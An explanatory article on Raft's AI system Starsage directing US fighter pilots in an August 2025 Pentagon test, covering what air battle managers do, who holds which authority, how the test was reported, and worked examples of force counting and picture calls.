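# The August 2025 Pentagon test in which Raft's AI system Starsage directed fighter pilots

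## What an air battle manager does and what authority the job carries

An air battle manager is a military officer who monitors the airspace from a ground station or a radar aircraft and directs fighters by radio and data link. In August 2025, US Air Force and Navy pilots flying F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took directions of this kind from Starsage, an artificial intelligence (AI) system made by the US company Raft. *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*, published by Fox News on 26 August 2025, was the first public account. How much of the job the software took over depends on what a battle manager does and on whose authority the manager gives directions.

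According to Paulson's *Air Battle Managers*, an article from the Air Force wing that flies radar aircraft, battle managers' core functions are to tell armed aircraft where the enemy is, match each aircraft with a target, sort out problems, speed up decisions and report results to headquarters. A captain Paulson interviewed compared the work to that of a football team's offensive coordinator, who changes the game plan from off the field. Fox News's comparison with civilian air traffic controllers fits only the part of the job that keeps aircraft from hitting each other, and even there the legal status differs. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine on the subject, *Command and Control* (2025), states that the service's main battle-management units are not certified to provide air traffic control.

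### Where battle managers sit and what they see

On the ground, many air battle managers work in a control and reporting center, a radar and command post that reports directly to the air operations center, the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign. When a reporter visited one such unit, call sign Kingpin, for Air Force Magazine's *Managing the CENTCOM Air Battle*, it was working from tents in the United Arab Emirates and directing fighters, bombers, tankers and drones over Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Four fixed sites, in New York, Washington, Alaska and Hawaii, do similar work to defend the United States.

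Airborne battle managers serve in the aircrew of the E-3 Sentry, an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft with a large rotating radar dome on its back. The U.S. Air Force says they run radar sensors and maintain radio nets with units on land, at sea and in the air. An E-3 crew can perform many, but not all, of the functions of a control and reporting center. The Navy and Marine Corps have their own controllers on ships, on the ground and in the E-2 Hawkeye, a smaller radar aircraft.

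Air battle managers combine radar with other sources of information. Their computers join successive radar returns into a track, a running estimate of one aircraft's position, course and identity. Transponder replies help distinguish friendly aircraft from unknown ones, and intelligence units add what they have learned from intercepted signals and reconnaissance flights. An Air Force squadron commander told Brown (2025), in *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, that a battle manager may receive data from across a theater or across the globe. DefenseScoop's *How the Air Force is experimenting with AI-enabled tech for battle management* describes a newer mobile kit, the Tactical Operations Center-Light, that merges hundreds of data feeds into one air picture, and reports that the Air Force had delivered 16 of them to units around the world.

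Much of this travels over Link 16, the encrypted data link on which US and allied forces share tracks and messages. Friendly aircraft report their own positions on it, and controllers use it to send text and to assign missions that show up on a cockpit display. The same assignment to target an enemy reads "Interdict" in an F-16, "Commit" in an F/A-18 and "Armed Recon" in an F-35. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air Control Communication* (2024), the manual on how US controllers and aircrews talk to each other, lists these equivalents. It comes from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures that the services share.

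### One mission, from tasking to landing

A flight of four F-16s assigned to protect a group of strike aircraft, for example, gets its mission from the Air Tasking Order, the daily document in which the air operations center assigns aircraft, missions and times. Companion documents set out the airspace the flight may use and the day's special instructions. Staff at the center keep amending all of these documents as weather, intelligence and the supply of aircraft change, so the plan the pilots studied on the ground may be out of date by the time they are airborne.

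The airfield's tower controls the F-16s at takeoff, and civilian air traffic control handles them wherever their route crosses civil airspace. The battle manager's part starts at check-in, the flight's first radio report to its controller, which it makes as it approaches the mission area. If everything matches the Air Tasking Order, the flight leader only needs to give a mission number and say "as fragged", which means as scheduled. If one jet has stayed behind with a fault, fuel is low, or a data link has failed, the leader has to say so. The controller confirms that the track on the screen is this flight and passes on any changes. The two also compare positions by bearing and distance from an agreed reference point called the bullseye, and their figures should agree to within three nautical miles.

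Meanwhile the controller tracks which aircraft have arrived. The strike cannot go ahead without its minimum force package, the smallest set of aircraft the mission requires, and the officer leading the mission needs to know when they are all present.

A fighter may have to refuel in the air before the fight, after it or both, and E-3 crews manage that refueling. Pilots report their fuel and weapons by color. YELLOW means a level will soon be too low to continue, and RED means it already is. ALSSA makes the controller responsible for arranging a replacement before a fighter has to call RED, so the controller must plan ahead for every flight on the frequency.

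When enemy aircraft appear, the controller describes them in a picture call, a short, fixed-format radio summary of where they are and how they are grouped. The fighters then normally divide up the enemy groups under a plan they briefed beforehand, and announce which group each has taken as its target. The controller checks those announcements against the radar picture and corrects a pilot who has mistaken one group for another. If nobody has taken a group that has come within the agreed range, the controller calls it "untargeted" or assigns a fighter to it. The controller gives a separate warning to any fighter about to come within threat range of such a group, which is 35 nautical miles by default.

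Controllers keep friendly aircraft apart throughout a mission. Under positive control, the controller identifies and tracks each aircraft on sensors and directs it by radio. Procedural control relies on routes, altitudes and holding points agreed in advance, and it still works when radar cannot detect an aircraft. On a busy frequency, safety-of-flight messages take priority over warnings about the enemy.

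On the way home, the flight leader reports losses, results, missiles fired and enemy tactics. Before the F-16s enter airspace that friendly missile batteries defend, the controller tries to make sure the jets' transponders are answering with the right codes. The pilots also hear about the weather and any closed runways at their base. If a jet has battle damage, the controller tracks it until the base's approach controllers take over or it leaves radar coverage.

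### Information, advice, instruction and order

In news reports about pilots, "taking directions" can refer to very different kinds of speech. Pilots and controllers distinguish between them partly with brevity codes, single words with fixed meanings that ALSSA collects in its *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025).

Giving a pilot information does not change who makes the decision. BANDIT means an aircraft positively identified as an enemy, but by definition the word does not imply authority to engage it. Similarly, a pilot who answers ROGER acknowledges a transmission but does not promise to act on it.

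Advice adds a judgment about what the facts mean. A controller may tell pilots that an enemy group is "leaning on" a particular fighter, meaning the controller thinks the group is about to attack that fighter. ALSSA's air control manual warns that such judgments are getting harder as enemy aircraft improve. Controllers give advice in the same radio format as position reports, so pilots have to know which words express a judgment.

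An instruction tells a particular aircraft to do something. COMMIT means intercept a group, and SKIP IT means leave a group alone. An instruction opens with the call sign of the aircraft that must act, while an informative call opens with the speaker's own. Whether a controller informs or instructs depends partly on service custom. When nobody has targeted an enemy group, controllers may generally either point it out or assign it, but Navy controllers are to assign it.

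A controller may read out an order on the radio, but the order rests on a commander's authority to use force. ENGAGE is a fire control order that directs or authorizes units to shoot at a designated target. HOLD FIRE is an emergency fire control order that requires the firing unit to stop shooting and destroy any missiles already in flight. "Direction", as pilots and controllers use the word, ranges from plain information to instructions but does not include orders.

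### Who holds which authority

The air component commander heads an air campaign, with authority that comes from the joint force commander and can be delegated in part. The mission commander leads one large mission from planning through execution and usually flies in it. The U.S. Air Force says the mission commander has delegated authority to make decisions on the air component commander's behalf, but expressly excludes command and control authority.

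Controllers also act on delegated authority. The air component commander may give a control and reporting center or an E-3 crew some or all of the authority to identify aircraft, commit fighters against them, authorize engagements and control airspace. Where friend and foe are hard to tell apart, the control and reporting center may be the lowest level that can approve an attack on enemy aircraft or missiles. Elsewhere, a fighter pilot who has determined that a group of aircraft is hostile and has met the rules of engagement may fire without asking a controller. Each theater's air defense plan, airspace plan and special instructions set out who holds which authority, according to ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024).

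The pilot in command has a different kind of authority. US civil and military flight rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the safe operation of one aircraft. In a single-seat fighter, that is the only person aboard. A pilot may therefore decline an instruction that would put the jet into a mountain, a thunderstorm or another aircraft, or leave it without enough fuel to get home. The pilot usually replies "unable" and gives a reason if there is time. A pilot must also refuse any shot that the rules of engagement forbid, no matter who called for it.

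This authority does not cover every disagreement. A pilot who thinks the tactics are poor can question them or take the matter to the mission commander. But a controller who says COMMIT with delegated authority is acting for the air component commander, and a pilot who ignores the call will have to explain why afterwards. Being responsible for the aircraft also does not give the pilot permission to use its weapons. If the controller says SKIP IT, the pilot may not attack that track except in self-defense.

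"Tactical control" has two meanings in military use. In everyday speech it means guiding aircraft during a mission. In joint doctrine it is a formal command authority, abbreviated TACON, which the joint force commander typically gives the air component commander over aircraft that the other services make available. The Air Force's doctrine of January 2025 states that "control" refers to authority, and calls what an E-3 crew does battle management. Yet ALSSA's air control manual, which the Air Force had endorsed three months earlier, defines a controller as the person "providing tactical control of an intercept or mission". Fox News's description of Starsage as a "tactical control system" makes sense only in the everyday meaning, since the formal authority belongs to commanders.

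### Terms for software in the job

An AI agent is a program that works toward a goal in several steps and chooses each step itself, such as which data to look up or which message to send. Developers use the term loosely for anything from a narrow assistant to a system that acts for hours without help.

A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect, as when a controller clears every radio call before the software transmits it. A human on the loop watches the software act by itself and can step in, as when a controller listens to the calls and interrupts if something is wrong.

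A military exercise can combine three kinds of participant. Live participants are real people in real aircraft, and virtual participants are real people in simulators. Simulated forces, which the services usually call constructive, are computer-generated, as sensor data can be. A pilot in a real F-16 can therefore hear a warning about enemy aircraft that exist only as tracks in a computer.

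## What happened in the August 2025 test

Fox News reported that the Air Force and Navy ran the test during a joint exercise to evaluate new weapons, communications equipment and battle-management systems. The article describes the scenario in six sentences, and almost nothing else about Starsage's part in the exercise is public.

### The reported sequence of events

The pilots first checked in with Starsage and confirmed that they were on track with the mission plan. Starsage compared their reports with the day's Air Tasking Order and a simulated sensor feed, which stood in for real radar data, then announced that the minimum force package was complete. In the background, the software prepared digital updates for the mission commander and other command-and-control agencies, but Fox did not report that the software sent them.

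Later in the scenario, the pilots asked for a threat assessment. Starsage analyzed its feed and answered with a picture call reporting a single heavy group of five enemy aircraft. Controllers call a group "heavy" when it has three or more aircraft.

A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and a pilot who wanted human direction could tell Starsage to call the manager. Fox did not report whether any pilot did so, or whether the manager had to approve Starsage's directions or only supervised and could intervene.

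In both calls in this account, Starsage only gave information, counting the friendly aircraft and describing the enemy ones. Fox did not describe it assigning targets, keeping aircraft apart, or doing any of a controller's other work. Nothing in the report corresponds to COMMIT or SKIP IT. The statement that pilots "took direction" from an AI system is therefore accurate only in the broad sense of "direction".

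Wrong information can still have serious consequences. If a controller miscounts and tells the mission commander that the minimum force package is complete, the commander may send bombers into defended airspace without their escort. But the reported check-in seems to have been easy, since the pilots confirmed that they were following the plan. Check-in is harder when a flight arrives one jet short or with a broken data link, and Fox mentioned no such case. The reported picture was also simple, because it had only one group and the controller did not have to describe how several groups were positioned relative to each other.

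### Where the account comes from

Morgan Phillips wrote the Fox News exclusive and interviewed one person about Starsage, Raft's founder and chief executive, Shubhi Mishra. Phillips quotes no pilot, battle manager, or Air Force or Navy official, and names no source for the sequence of events. Fox credited the two pictures of Starsage in use to Raft. A third picture, a Marine Corps photograph of an F-35, illustrates the type of aircraft. Raft later reposted the whole article on its website, but the copy adds no evidence.

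Fox News was less careful in a video caption it published alongside the article. The caption, which credits Raft, describes the first successful tests of "Army and Navy fighter jets tactically controlled by AI", but the US Army has no fighter jets, and the article names the Air Force and the Navy. Fox also gave no standard for judging the tests successful.

Other outlets mostly retold Fox's story, and several details changed. The mildest version, Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025), appeared a day later. Its text describes the pilots as "consulting" the system, which is closer to the reported events than the headline's "taking directions". But it also says they used Starsage to confirm that their flight path was on track, whereas in Fox's account the pilots themselves confirmed the mission plan.

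Reports of the test on different websites repeat one account, and the later versions tend to make stronger claims. Fox said Starsage prepared to update the mission commander, but ExecutiveBiz's *Air Force, Navy Test Raft AI Air Battle Manager System During Exercise* says it helped to do so. AvBrief's *AI Battle Manager Tested* says Starsage "replaces" the battle managers who tell pilots where to fly and when to fight. Fox said a human battle manager was present throughout, and it reported no call about when to fight.

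Newsmax (2025) alone carried a further statement from Mishra, who said that the Defense Department "is saturated with legacy systems" and predicted that the technology would be a game changer, pending more large-scale tests and closer integration with human commanders. The two outlets differed on who ran the test. Fox wrote that the Air Force and Navy ran it using Raft's system, while Newsmax wrote that Raft tested its own system in a learning exercise for both the pilots and the software. The difference bears on who chose the scenarios and who decided what counted as success.

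According to Fox News, Mishra claimed that Starsage cuts decision time from minutes to seconds, improves accuracy, and could have prevented the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport. The article gives no measurements from the test to support any of these claims. Mishra also told Fox News that a human battle manager helps several pilots at once, while Raft designed its agent to serve each pilot one-to-one. Fox did not report whether every pilot in the test had a separate agent. If they did, the agents must have shared what they heard, because one pilot's check-in cannot show that the whole force is present.

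### What is not public

The gaps in the record cover most of what an outsider would need to judge the test:

- The name and place of the exercise. Fox gave only its purpose. The test is a different event from the Air Force's DASH experiments with AI battle-management tools, one of which took place at about the same time.
- The number of pilots, scenarios and runs. Fox's phrase "each scenario" implies more than one, but the article describes events from only one.
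- How the pilots and Starsage communicated. They may have used aircraft radios or the voice network of a simulator.
- Errors. Fox gave no figures for misheard pilots, wrong or late calls, or occasions when the human battle manager stepped in.
- A comparison with people. Fox did not report that a human controller worked through the same scenarios, so the claim about minutes and seconds has no published baseline.
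- The pilots' opinions of the calls they heard.

The missing error figures are the most surprising of these. With a simulated feed, the people running an exercise know how many enemy aircraft there are and where they are at each moment, so they can check every picture call for accuracy. This is much harder with real radar data. Fox reported that Starsage called a group of five but did not say that the simulation contained one. It presumably did, but no one has published the score for that or any other call.

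Neither the Air Force nor the Navy appears to have published its own account of the test. There also appears to be no public record of a second Starsage test with fighter pilots in 2026. Later mentions are retellings of the Fox article, which some websites have reposted without making the original date clear.

### Real aircraft or simulators

Fox News ran one of Raft's pictures with a caption about a pilot testing Starsage in a "live combat drill". The network's AI newsletter, *DOD tests AI battle manager Starsage in live fighter jet training mission*, also used the word "live". But according to the article, Starsage worked from a simulated sensor feed.

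Both statements can be true, since pilots in real jets can face computer-generated enemies. *Blending Live Enemies With Virtual Ones Is Transforming The Way Fighter Pilots* (Hunter, 2022) describes missions that mix real opponents with virtual ones. The US exercise Bamboo Eagle 26-1, held in early 2026, also combined the two. Defence Industry Europe's *Royal Air Force deepens command role in Bamboo Eagle 26-1* reports that live aircraft flew in set airspace while a network placed them in a battle with thousands of virtual and computer-generated participants. The pilots who spoke to Starsage could also have been flying real jets in a partly simulated battle.

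The pilots could equally have been in simulators. Starsage checked their reports against the simulated feed before it declared the force complete, which suggests that the feed included the friendly aircraft as well as the enemy. Simulators produce such a feed easily because a computer already holds every aircraft's position. An exercise network can also add the positions of real jets to a simulated picture, so the feed only suggests that the pilots were in simulators. AvBrief stated that real pilots "were flying the fighters", but it cited only Fox, which did not say so. Fox wrote that the force-package announcement signaled that enough aircraft were airborne, but the announcement would mean the same thing in a simulation.

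The captions are weak evidence to the contrary, because Raft has used the word "live" loosely. In a May 2025 press release about an earlier exercise, Raft wrote that Starsage had spoken with "live pilots" over a simulation network. If those pilots were in simulators, the military services would call them "virtual".

What the test demonstrated depends on whether the pilots were airborne or in simulators. A pilot in a real fighter talks through an oxygen mask while turning hard, on a radio that picks up static and other people's transmissions. Real jets can also collide, and a controller who has only simulated data cannot keep them apart. If the pilots were airborne, someone with real radar must have done that. In either setting, Starsage did not have to handle real sensor errors, such as missed aircraft or two tracks for one jet, unless the exercise staff built similar errors into the feed,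 which Fox did not report.

### Starsage at Project Convergence Capstone 5

The exercise in Raft's May press release was Project Convergence Capstone 5, part of a series of large experiments that the US Army hosts for all the services. A photograph in Brown's article on air battle managers shows one of them, First Lieutenant Kaitlin Volk, running part of the exercise at Fort Irwin, California, on 11 March 2025. Starsage operated from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, alongside the 805th Combat Training Squadron.

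Raft announced half a dozen firsts from the exercise. Starsage connected to two of the Air Force's mobile command posts, called Tactical Operations Center-Light kits, one in Guam and one at Nellis. It answered a human crew member's request for information in real time. It also used live radios through the kit's communications server, after Raft's engineers found and fixed a previously unknown fault in a filter. Raft wrote a program that let Starsage take in Link 16 data, and reported that the system tracked live aircraft missions with "near-perfect" accuracy.

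Raft wrote that in the August test Starsage connected to the Distributed Mission Operations Center, the Air Force's main simulation network, where it "successfully communicated with live pilots and provided tactical control". Its release does not identify the pilots or their aircraft, or include what Starsage told them. Given the network, the pilots were probably in simulators, but AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the center can also control and augment the mix of live, virtual and computer-generated forces at Bamboo Eagle, an exercise in which real aircraft fly.

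The release provides little evidence of quality. Raft reported that unnamed human operators found Starsage's speech "nearly flawless" despite poor audio, but did not give the number of transmissions, the error rate or a description of the mistakes. By Raft's account, Starsage had exercised tactical control over human pilots about five months before the test that Fox called a first. Starsage had also taken part in a DASH experiment, which Raft announced in April 2025.

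### How much of "first" survives

Fox claimed that this was the first time US fighter pilots had taken direction from an AI air battle manager. It also claimed, more broadly, that the picture call was the first time an AI system had provided real-time tactical awareness in the air battle space. Newsmax more cautiously called the exercise "one of the earliest" full-scale US military tests of AI in a battlefield scenario, though no published detail supports "full-scale".

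The broader claim is hard to defend. In December 2020 the Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with a pilot at the controls and an AI program, ARTUµ, handling the sensors and tactical navigation. The two shared one radar during a simulated missile strike. The program's main job was to find enemy missile launchers while the pilot watched for hostile aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force. Will Roper, then the service's head of acquisition, wrote in remarks included in TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* that ARTUµ had the final say on whether the radar searched for missiles or protected the aircraft, with no pilot override. He also called the program the flight's mission commander, which exaggerates its role, since it managed one aircraft's radar and route. Still, an AI system was supplying tactical information to a military pilot in flight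 more than four years before Starsage's picture call.

A Swedish trial came closer to software directing a fighter pilot. Between May and June 2025, the aircraft maker Saab and the defense company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, on board. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reported that the pilot handed control of the jet to Centaur over three flights, and that the software showed it could cue the pilot to fire missiles. A cue to fire is much more consequential than a description of where the enemy is. However, Centaur gave the cue in the jet it was flying and was not managing a wider force, so it was not doing a battle manager's job.

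Saab has just as much commercial interest in its product as Raft has, but it published the kind of test details that are unavailable for the August test. Saab (2025) reported that the third flight took place on 3 June against a real Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and at times cut off the data from command and control to see how Centaur performed.

Later flights in which AI controls a fighter do not affect Starsage's claim, because they came after the test and involve a different skill. In July 2026 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida (DARPA, 2026). A pilot on board watches the agent and can switch between human and AI control. In November 2026 Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen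 E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Such agents decide how one aircraft should maneuver, and doing that well is poor evidence that an AI can do a battle manager's job.

The August test was unusual because software directed human pilots, whereas in other trials people directed AI-controlled aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) describes a simulated mission over Iowa in which a human battle manager in an L-39 jet sent commands by touchscreen to AI-controlled aircraft. Two years later, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026), an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to an uncrewed fighter made by Anduril. News coverage tends to group all of these events together as AI in air combat.

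Mishra implied that the US was ahead of its adversaries, telling Fox, "We haven't seen our enemies test any similar technology." That describes only what Raft had seen, but ExecutiveBiz reported it as the much stronger claim that no adversary is testing such technology. Neither outlet offered evidence for the claim. China is the obvious country to check, but Raft might not have heard of a Chinese trial, because China's armed forces would have good reason to keep a test of an AI air controller secret, just as the US services have published little about this one. The remark is best read as an executive's opinion about a product the company sells.

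Fox's narrower claim has to be limited to US pilots, because the Gripen pilot had already received firing cues from software. It also has to be limited to fighter pilots, because of the U-2 flight and because Raft had already claimed tactical control of pilots at Capstone 5 without identifying what they flew. With those limits, the August 2025 test was the first publicly reported occasion on which pilots identified as US fighter pilots checked in with an AI system acting as their controller and received a picture call from it. The sensor data was simulated, and a human battle manager was monitoring. If Raft disclosed that the Capstone 5 pilots were also flying fighters or fighter simulators, the earlier exercise might have been the first.

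## How a controller checks in a force and describes the enemy

In August 2025, Starsage reportedly counted a force at check-in and described an enemy group. Both jobs follow written rules that anyone can work through by hand, set out in the current editions of ALSSA's manuals on air control communication and brevity codes. A working group on the brevity codes was due to meet in May 2026, so some of the code words may change. The examples below use invented call signs, forces and positions.

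### Counting the force

Suppose a strike needs at least eight fighters and two jammers, which are aircraft that transmit signals to disrupt enemy radars and radios. The fighters fly in two flights of four, with the call signs Hatchet and Lancer. The jammers' call sign is Static, and the controller's is Anvil.

The flights call Anvil on a frequency reserved for check-in, so routine messages do not interrupt pilots already fighting. Hatchet's leader checks in "as fragged", and Anvil matches the flight to a track using a transponder reply, a position report over Link 16 or a coded challenge. Anvil also checks that Hatchet has the current WORDS, numbered bulletins of changes to the mission. If Hatchet took off with the first bulletin and the second is now in force, Anvil passes on only the second. The flight then switches to the frequency it will fight on.

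Static checks in with both jammers. Lancer's leader checks in "with exceptions" and reports three aircraft instead of four.

Anvil now has seven fighters and two jammers, so the minimum is not met. Anvil would tell the mission commander something like "minus Lancer 4, minimum forces not met". The controller has to count each type separately, because nine fighters and one jammer would also make ten aircraft but would still fail the plan. In one of ALSSA's examples, the controller reports a package as one aircraft short with minimum forces met, which can happen when planners send more than the minimum.

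ALSSA makes the mission commander responsible for ensuring that the minimum is present, but doesn't specify how to search for a missing jet. A sensible controller would first find out whether Lancer 4 is late or not coming by asking Lancer's leader, looking for the jet on Link 16 and listening on the backup frequency that lost pilots use. If the jet has broken down, Anvil can look for another fighter with enough fuel and the right missiles. That fighter probably belongs to another mission, so moving it requires approval.

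The mission commander can wait, accept a replacement, change the plan or cancel. The call for a ten-minute wait is "Rolex 10". Rolex always counts from the original start time, so if the strike was due at 1500, "Rolex 10" moves it to 1510, and a later "Rolex 15" moves it to 1515. Software that added the two delays would wrongly set the force's arrival for 1525, ten minutes after everyone else expected it.

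Waiting also burns fuel, so Anvil has to check whether the seven fighters already on station can still finish the mission. Anvil may also have to request a longer attack window for the bombers. After any change of timing, ALSSA suggests a roll call in which flight leaders answer with their call signs in a set order. If one stays silent, the mission commander can ask the controller where that flight is. Anvil does not announce that the minimum is met until an eighth fighter has checked in, and then only if no other aircraft has dropped out.

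The arithmetic is simple. It is harder to keep the list correct while aircraft break down, run low on fuel and swap missions, and to know whether a jet that has arrived with a failed radar still counts as one of the eight. Whether it counts depends on what the planners wanted it for.

### Building a picture call

A contact is a single radar return. A group is any number of contacts within three nautical miles of each other in azimuth (side to side) and range (near to far). Controllers give bullseye positions as a magnetic bearing and a distance, rounded to the nearest degree and nautical mile.

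Suppose Anvil sees five contacts between 089 and 091 degrees from the bullseye and between 39 and 41 miles out. At 40 miles, one degree is about 0.7 of a mile across, so even the two contacts farthest apart are only about 2.4 miles from each other. They make one group, at bullseye 090 degrees, 40 miles. They are at 25,000 feet and flying west, and Anvil has identified them as enemy aircraft that the rules of engagement allow pilots to shoot. The call is:

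"Anvil, single group bullseye zero-nine-zero forty, twenty-five thousand, track west, hostile, heavy, five contacts."

A controller always gives the number of groups first, then their position, altitude, direction, identity and any extra details. If the radar could not separate the contacts but Anvil judged that there were at least three, Anvil would say "heavy" and give no number. Altitude does not determine which contacts form a group. If two of a group's five contacts were at 10,000 feet, they would still belong to it, and Anvil would call the altitudes as a "stack", with the higher one first.

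Extra details can include speed, but the two manuals define "fast" differently. The threshold is 660 knots in the air control manual and 600 knots in the ALSSA brevity manual, which is six months newer. A developer who loads both into a system has to decide whether it should call an aircraft flying at 630 knots "fast".

### From the bullseye to one cockpit

The bullseye call gives every pilot the same numbers, and each pilot has to work out what they mean from where that pilot is. Hatchet 1 is at bullseye 180 degrees, 30 miles, which is 30 miles south of the reference point. The enemy group is 40 miles east of it. From Hatchet 1, then, the group is 40 miles to the east and 30 miles to the north. Those are the short sides of a right triangle:

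- distance = √(40² + 30²) = 50 nautical miles
- bearing = arctan(40 ÷ 30) ≈ 53 degrees, spoken as "zero-five-three"

In practice a cockpit display can do this sum. A controller can also do it for the pilot, in a format called BRAA, for bearing, range, altitude and aspect. Aspect is how directly the target is pointing at the fighter. Seen from the group, Hatchet 1 lies on a bearing of 233 degrees, and the group is heading 270, so the fighter is 37 degrees off its nose. ALSSA calls anything up to 30 degrees "hot" and from 31 to 70 "flank". Anvil would therefore say:

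"Hatchet 1, single group BRAA zero-five-three fifty, twenty-five thousand, flank west, hostile, heavy, five contacts."

To a fighter directly over the bullseye, the same group would be 40 miles due east and hot. A BRAA call is correct for only one aircraft, so controllers use it to answer or warn a particular pilot and use the bullseye for the general picture. Mixing up the formats is dangerous. If Hatchet 1 took "zero-nine-zero forty" for a BRAA call, the pilot would search due east for a group to the northeast. ALSSA forbids shortening "bullseye" to "bull" because it sounds too much like "BRAA" over a radio.

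### How grouping and identity change the pilot's choice

Now let two of the five aircraft drop ten miles back, directly behind the other three as Hatchet 1 sees them. The call becomes:

"Anvil, two groups range ten, track west. Lead group bullseye zero-nine-zero forty, twenty-five thousand, hostile, heavy, three contacts. Trail group twenty-five thousand, hostile, two contacts."

There are still five enemy aircraft, but the pilots have a different problem. A flight of four can fire all its missiles at a single group. If it does that to the lead group here, it may have few missiles left and be badly placed when the trail group arrives. At 480 knots, an aircraft covers ten miles in 75 seconds.

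If the two aircraft were instead off to one side, at about the same distance from the fighters, Anvil would call "two groups azimuth" and name them north and south. The flight leader might then send one pair of fighters against each group. Pilots brief these responses before takeoff and choose between them based on the label they hear, so a wrong label can lead them to carry out the wrong plan.

The labels depend on sharp limits, and near a limit a one-mile radar error can change the label. For two groups, ALSSA sets the limit at 45 degrees from the nearer one. If the second group is ten miles to the side and nine miles back, the picture is "azimuth", but if it is nine miles to the side and ten miles back, the picture is "range". Three groups side by side are a "wall" if the middle one is no more than five miles behind the others, and a "champagne" if it is farther back.

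The controller also has to leave out detail in large raids. If there are four or more groups and the fighters have not yet committed to an intercept, the controller gives the total but describes only three. The group closest to the fighters usually comes first, then the most capable, the highest and the largest. However, an enemy bomber can take priority over a nearer enemy fighter if the bomber is approaching the point where the mission would fail. To choose between them, the controller has to know the purpose of the mission, which the radar does not show.

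The identity word matters even more than the grouping. "Hostile" means that the rules of engagement authorize firing on the five aircraft. If Anvil had said "bogey", they would be unknown, and Hatchet 1 would need to have them identified before shooting. "Bandit" would make them enemy aircraft but would not clear anyone to fire. If the five had been friendly, Anvil would leave them out of the picture and, with no other aircraft around, report "picture clean". If a friendly jet came within five miles of the hostile group, Anvil could answer a pilot's request for an identity with "furball", which warns that the two sides are mixed together.

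Link 16 has its own "hostile" label, and ALSSA prints a boxed warning against confusing it with the spoken word "hostile." Some theaters' rules let a controller rely on the identity shown on the data link. Elsewhere, software that simply read the label aloud could wrongly tell a pilot that firing was authorized.

### Testing "minutes to seconds"

Mishra told Fox News that pilots could make decisions in seconds that once took minutes. Old information is a problem in air combat because a target at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a two-minute-old position is 16 miles off. By then the group in the example, still flying west, would be at bullseye 090 degrees, 24 miles. If Hatchet 1 had circled in place, the group would be 38 miles away on a bearing of 039, and a pilot searching along the old bearing of 053 would be looking 14 degrees too far to the right.

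| Delay | Distance covered at 480 knots | Where such a delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.3 nautical miles | Response time credited to Starsage in an earlier experiment |
| 10 seconds | 1.3 nautical miles | One spoken answer |
| 30 seconds | 4 nautical miles | Time without sensor updates after which a controller reports a group as "faded" |
| 70 seconds | 9.3 nautical miles | Wait for the last of eight pilots in a queue |
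| 2 minutes | 16 nautical miles | Lowest reading of "minutes" |

Human controllers probably don't take minutes over a picture call, because they watch the tracks continuously and have most of the answer before a pilot asks. ALSSA's rules also limit the use of old data. Controllers should stop giving a group's position one minute after it is reported faded. ALSSA does give a preparation time for one kind of summary, the "lowdown", which covers threats on the ground and at sea, such as missile batteries. Pilots should allow 30 to 60 seconds for it.

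The claim is more believable for work like replacing Lancer 4. A controller may have to search the Air Tasking Order, compare several flights' fuel and weapons, and talk to two or three other units, which could easily take minutes. Software with access to those records might suggest a replacement in seconds, although somebody would still have to approve it.

Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* gives a more specific figure, from the DASH experiment that Raft joined in Las Vegas before the August test. Starsage reportedly identified and responded to hostile formations in under two seconds, with a 99% success rate. That figure measures the software's response time, not how long a pilot took to decide. A spoken call is too slow and imprecise to make full use of that speed. Rounding to the nearest mile allows an error of half a mile,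 which a 480-knot target takes almost four seconds to fly. Anvil's first call takes another eight to ten seconds to say clearly, whether a person or a computer says it.

### One agent for each pilot

Mishra also argued for giving each pilot a separate agent. If eight pilots ask one controller for help at the same moment and each needs a ten-second answer, the first gets an answer at once and the last waits 70 seconds for theirs to begin. The average wait is 35 seconds, which is far too long for a pilot with an enemy closing in.

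Controllers answer pilots by urgency rather than in the order they ask. ALSSA's list ranks a pilot whose warning receiver shows an enemy radar locked on above one who wants a group identified, and both above one who wants the general picture. The least urgent question should therefore wait longest. If all eight pilots want the general picture, a single bullseye call answers them all in ten seconds. One person directing eight pilots is a bottleneck mainly when they need different answers.

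Eight agents would remove the queue if each had its own channel. On one shared frequency, the last pilot would still wait 70 seconds, because it carries only one voice at a time. Two agents transmitting together could block each other.

Fox's article gives an example of this in the collision near Reagan National Airport, which Mishra said the technology could have prevented. Investigators found that the helicopter crew never heard an instruction to pass behind the airliner, because another transmission had "stepped on" it. A computer's voice on the same frequency could have been lost in the same way, unless the system noticed and repeated the call. The article also says that nobody warned the airliner's pilots about the helicopter. Mishra's argument is stronger on this point, because an agent assigned to that one crew might have warned them.

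Messages on a cockpit display would avoid the queue without needing more voice channels. ALSSA already prefers data links for sending mission bulletins. But reading takes a pilot's eyes off other things, and a busy pilot may not want more information in any form. Once pilots start choosing targets and firing, their calls take priority over the controller's. A pilot who has taken over the intercept can say "Judy", which tells the controller to keep transmissions to a minimum. A personal agent would also have to limit its messages at such times.

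### What pilots lose when they hear different calls

A shared frequency is slow partly because everyone has to listen to everyone else, but listening is useful because everyone hears the same picture call. ALSSA describes this call as establishing a common image of the air battle. Each group keeps its name until it is destroyed or no longer matters, or until the controller announces a "new picture", which replaces the old names for all players at once.

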